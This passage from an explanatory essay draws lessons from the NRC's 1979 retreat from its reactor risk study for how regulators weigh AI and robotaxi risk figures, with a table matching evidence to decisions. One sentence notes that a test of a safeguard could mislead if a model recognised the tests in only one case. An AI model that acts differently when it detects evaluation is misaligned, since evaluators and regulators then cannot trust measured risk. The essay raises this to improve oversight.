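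On January 18, 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. It didn't give up on the method, though. The review group had called the study a substantial advance, and the NRC supported wider use of such calculations, under new instructions to its staff:

- They could use the study to compare alternative designs or requirements, if they took the criticisms into account.
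- They could not use its probabilities as the principal basis for any regulatory decision.
- They could compare its overall results with other hazards only if they also gave the wide range of uncertainty.
- They had to send the review group's report along with every future copy of the study.

Comparing the risks of two designs is more reliable than estimating the risk of one, because some errors cancel out. If an engineer estimates that valves stick a tenth as often as they really do, and both designs depend equally on those valves, the ratio between their risks is still correct. The errors don't cancel when someone compares the calculated risk of a reactor with the recorded risk of driving.

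The following week, the MacNeil/Lehrer Report broadcast *Nuclear Reactors* described the withdrawal as a psychological boost for opponents of nuclear energy. The withdrawal came while the Carter administration was trying to speed up approval of new plants.

Ten weeks after the withdrawal, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident caused no immediate deaths, so it didn't disprove the estimates of fatal accidents. But according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Power Plant Accident Considerations Under the National Environmental Policy Act*, it showed that the agency had to change how it considered serious accidents.

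In 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced that the risk from reactor accidents was very low. In 1986, it issued safety goals to define broadly what level of radiological risk is acceptable. One goal is that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. For an American with a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of accidental death, that is an added risk of 1 in 2 million a year, or 2,500 times the risk in the 1975 press release.

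### What carries over to AI

The precedent matters most for language models, whose developers also judge the chance of disasters that nobody has been able to count. It matters less for Waymo's crash rates, because both sides of that comparison come mainly from real crashes. Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes fall in between.

Common cause failures also occur in AI systems. One software fault can affect a whole fleet of robotaxis, and several tests of a language model can share a weakness.

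The gap between a summary and the work behind it does too. Lewis's group could find the gap because it had the whole study, just as METR could check Anthropic's public wording against the private figures. But Lewis's group worked for the regulator, at Congress's prompting, while METR needs the developer's permission.

AI models change much faster than reactors. More than three years passed between the publication of the reactor study and the withdrawal of the endorsement, but most of the reactors stayed much the same in that time. Anthropic released several generations of models in 2026 alone. If a review of its risk reports took three years, hardly anyone would still be using the models it covered, and any errors in the reports would already have affected decisions about later models.

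The NRC could also tell its staff to keep using the sound parts of the study, because a valve, unlike a piece of a language model, is a separate object that engineers can test. For now, the equivalent of comparing two reactor designs is probably running the same tests on a model with and without a particular safeguard. That comparison could still mislead if the model recognised the tests in only one case.

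The last difference is that the NRC itself told the public in 1975 that the risk was very low, whereas most statements about AI risk come from developers. The NRC therefore had a claim of its own to retract, and a regulator that repeats a developer's figure in its own press release takes on the same problem.

### What each decision requires

Officials make different decisions at different stages, and a figure that helps with one decision can mislead in another. In the table, "evidence" means an experiment, operating data or a documented review, and "reasoning" means the entry follows from the arithmetic or from the decision's purpose.

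| Decision | Quantity needed | Form that supplies it | Form likely to mislead | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First permission | The highest rate of serious harm still compatible with the tests, and reasons to think rarer harms are under control | An upper limit with its exposure, plus a safety case | "No failures so far", or a single estimate without a range | Evidence that stated ranges can be too narrow (the reactor study); otherwise reasoning |
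| Expansion to new places or users | Expected number of failures at the new scale and in the new conditions | Absolute rates for each type of place or user, multiplied by planned use | One relative reduction averaged over existing use | Evidence that relative figures sway clinicians, and that Waymo's absolute rates vary less between cities; otherwise reasoning |
| Investigation after an incident | What happened, and how often the same situation arises | A full account, with near misses and the number of similar situations | The average for the whole fleet, or a shocking case on its own | Reasoning, with the Cruise case as an illustration |
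| Recall | Whether a fault is present, and whether the fix removed it | Failures per relevant encounter, before and after the fix | Overall comparison with human drivers | Reasoning |
| Public warning | A person's chance of harm with and without the hazard, and what they can do about it | Two absolute risks with the same denominator | "Twice as likely", or "low" without a number | Evidence from lay readers of medical information; reasoning for AI |

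A company first applying for permission to operate usually has little experience to report. If a new robotaxi company has driven a million miles without an injury crash, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77, so the record shows only that the new cars' rate is probably at least 20% lower than that of human drivers. The official has to rely on the safety case for the rest, including harms too rare to appear in a million miles.

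When a company expands, its existing percentage reduction in crashes can be a poor guide to how many it will have. Suppose Waymo planned to drive 20 million miles a year in a new city where human drivers have 3 injury crashes per million miles. At its lowest and highest rates so far (0.52 and 0.86 per million miles), it would have about 10 to 17 injury crashes a year. At its largest and smallest reductions relative to human drivers (90% and 65%), it would have 6 to 21. Both ranges assume that the new city resembles the old ones, which a city with heavy snow would not.

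New users can change the risk as much as new streets can. If a developer opens a model to the public after trying it with vetted companies, a low rate of misuse in the trial is weak evidence of how much misuse will follow, because few of the vetted users wanted to do harm. The official needs to know how often the safeguards fail against people determined to defeat them, and roughly how many such people to expect.

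After an incident, an investigator has to avoid being misled by either a good average or a shocking case. Regulators couldn't learn from a good average what Cruise's cars did after hitting somebody. But an investigator who has just watched a video of a child being hit may be swayed by the image, like the clinicians who pictured a violent patient. Asking how many times the cars passed children in similar conditions doesn't make the collision less serious, but it helps to distinguish a rare misfortune from a fault that will soon hurt someone else.

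A recall concerns one fault, so the relevant exposure is only the driving in which that fault could occur, which is much less than total mileage. If a company's cars illegally passed 1 in 200 stopped school buses before a software fix, it would need about 600 encounters with stopped buses without a violation to show that the rate had fallen at all. A fleet can drive millions of miles without meeting that many, especially in the summer holidays. The company could therefore truthfully report "no violations in 10 million miles since the fix" even if the fix didn't work.

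A public warning has to reach people who will spend only a few seconds on it. If an update to a chatbot raised the chance of a dangerous answer to a medical question from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, describing the answer as "twice as likely" could cause a scare like the one that followed the 1995 warning about the contraceptive pill. A regulator could give both numbers and tell people which questions to take to a doctor until the developer fixes the problem. If the chance had instead risen from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, the relative increase would be the same, but the regulator should probably tell people to stop asking the chatbot any medical questions.
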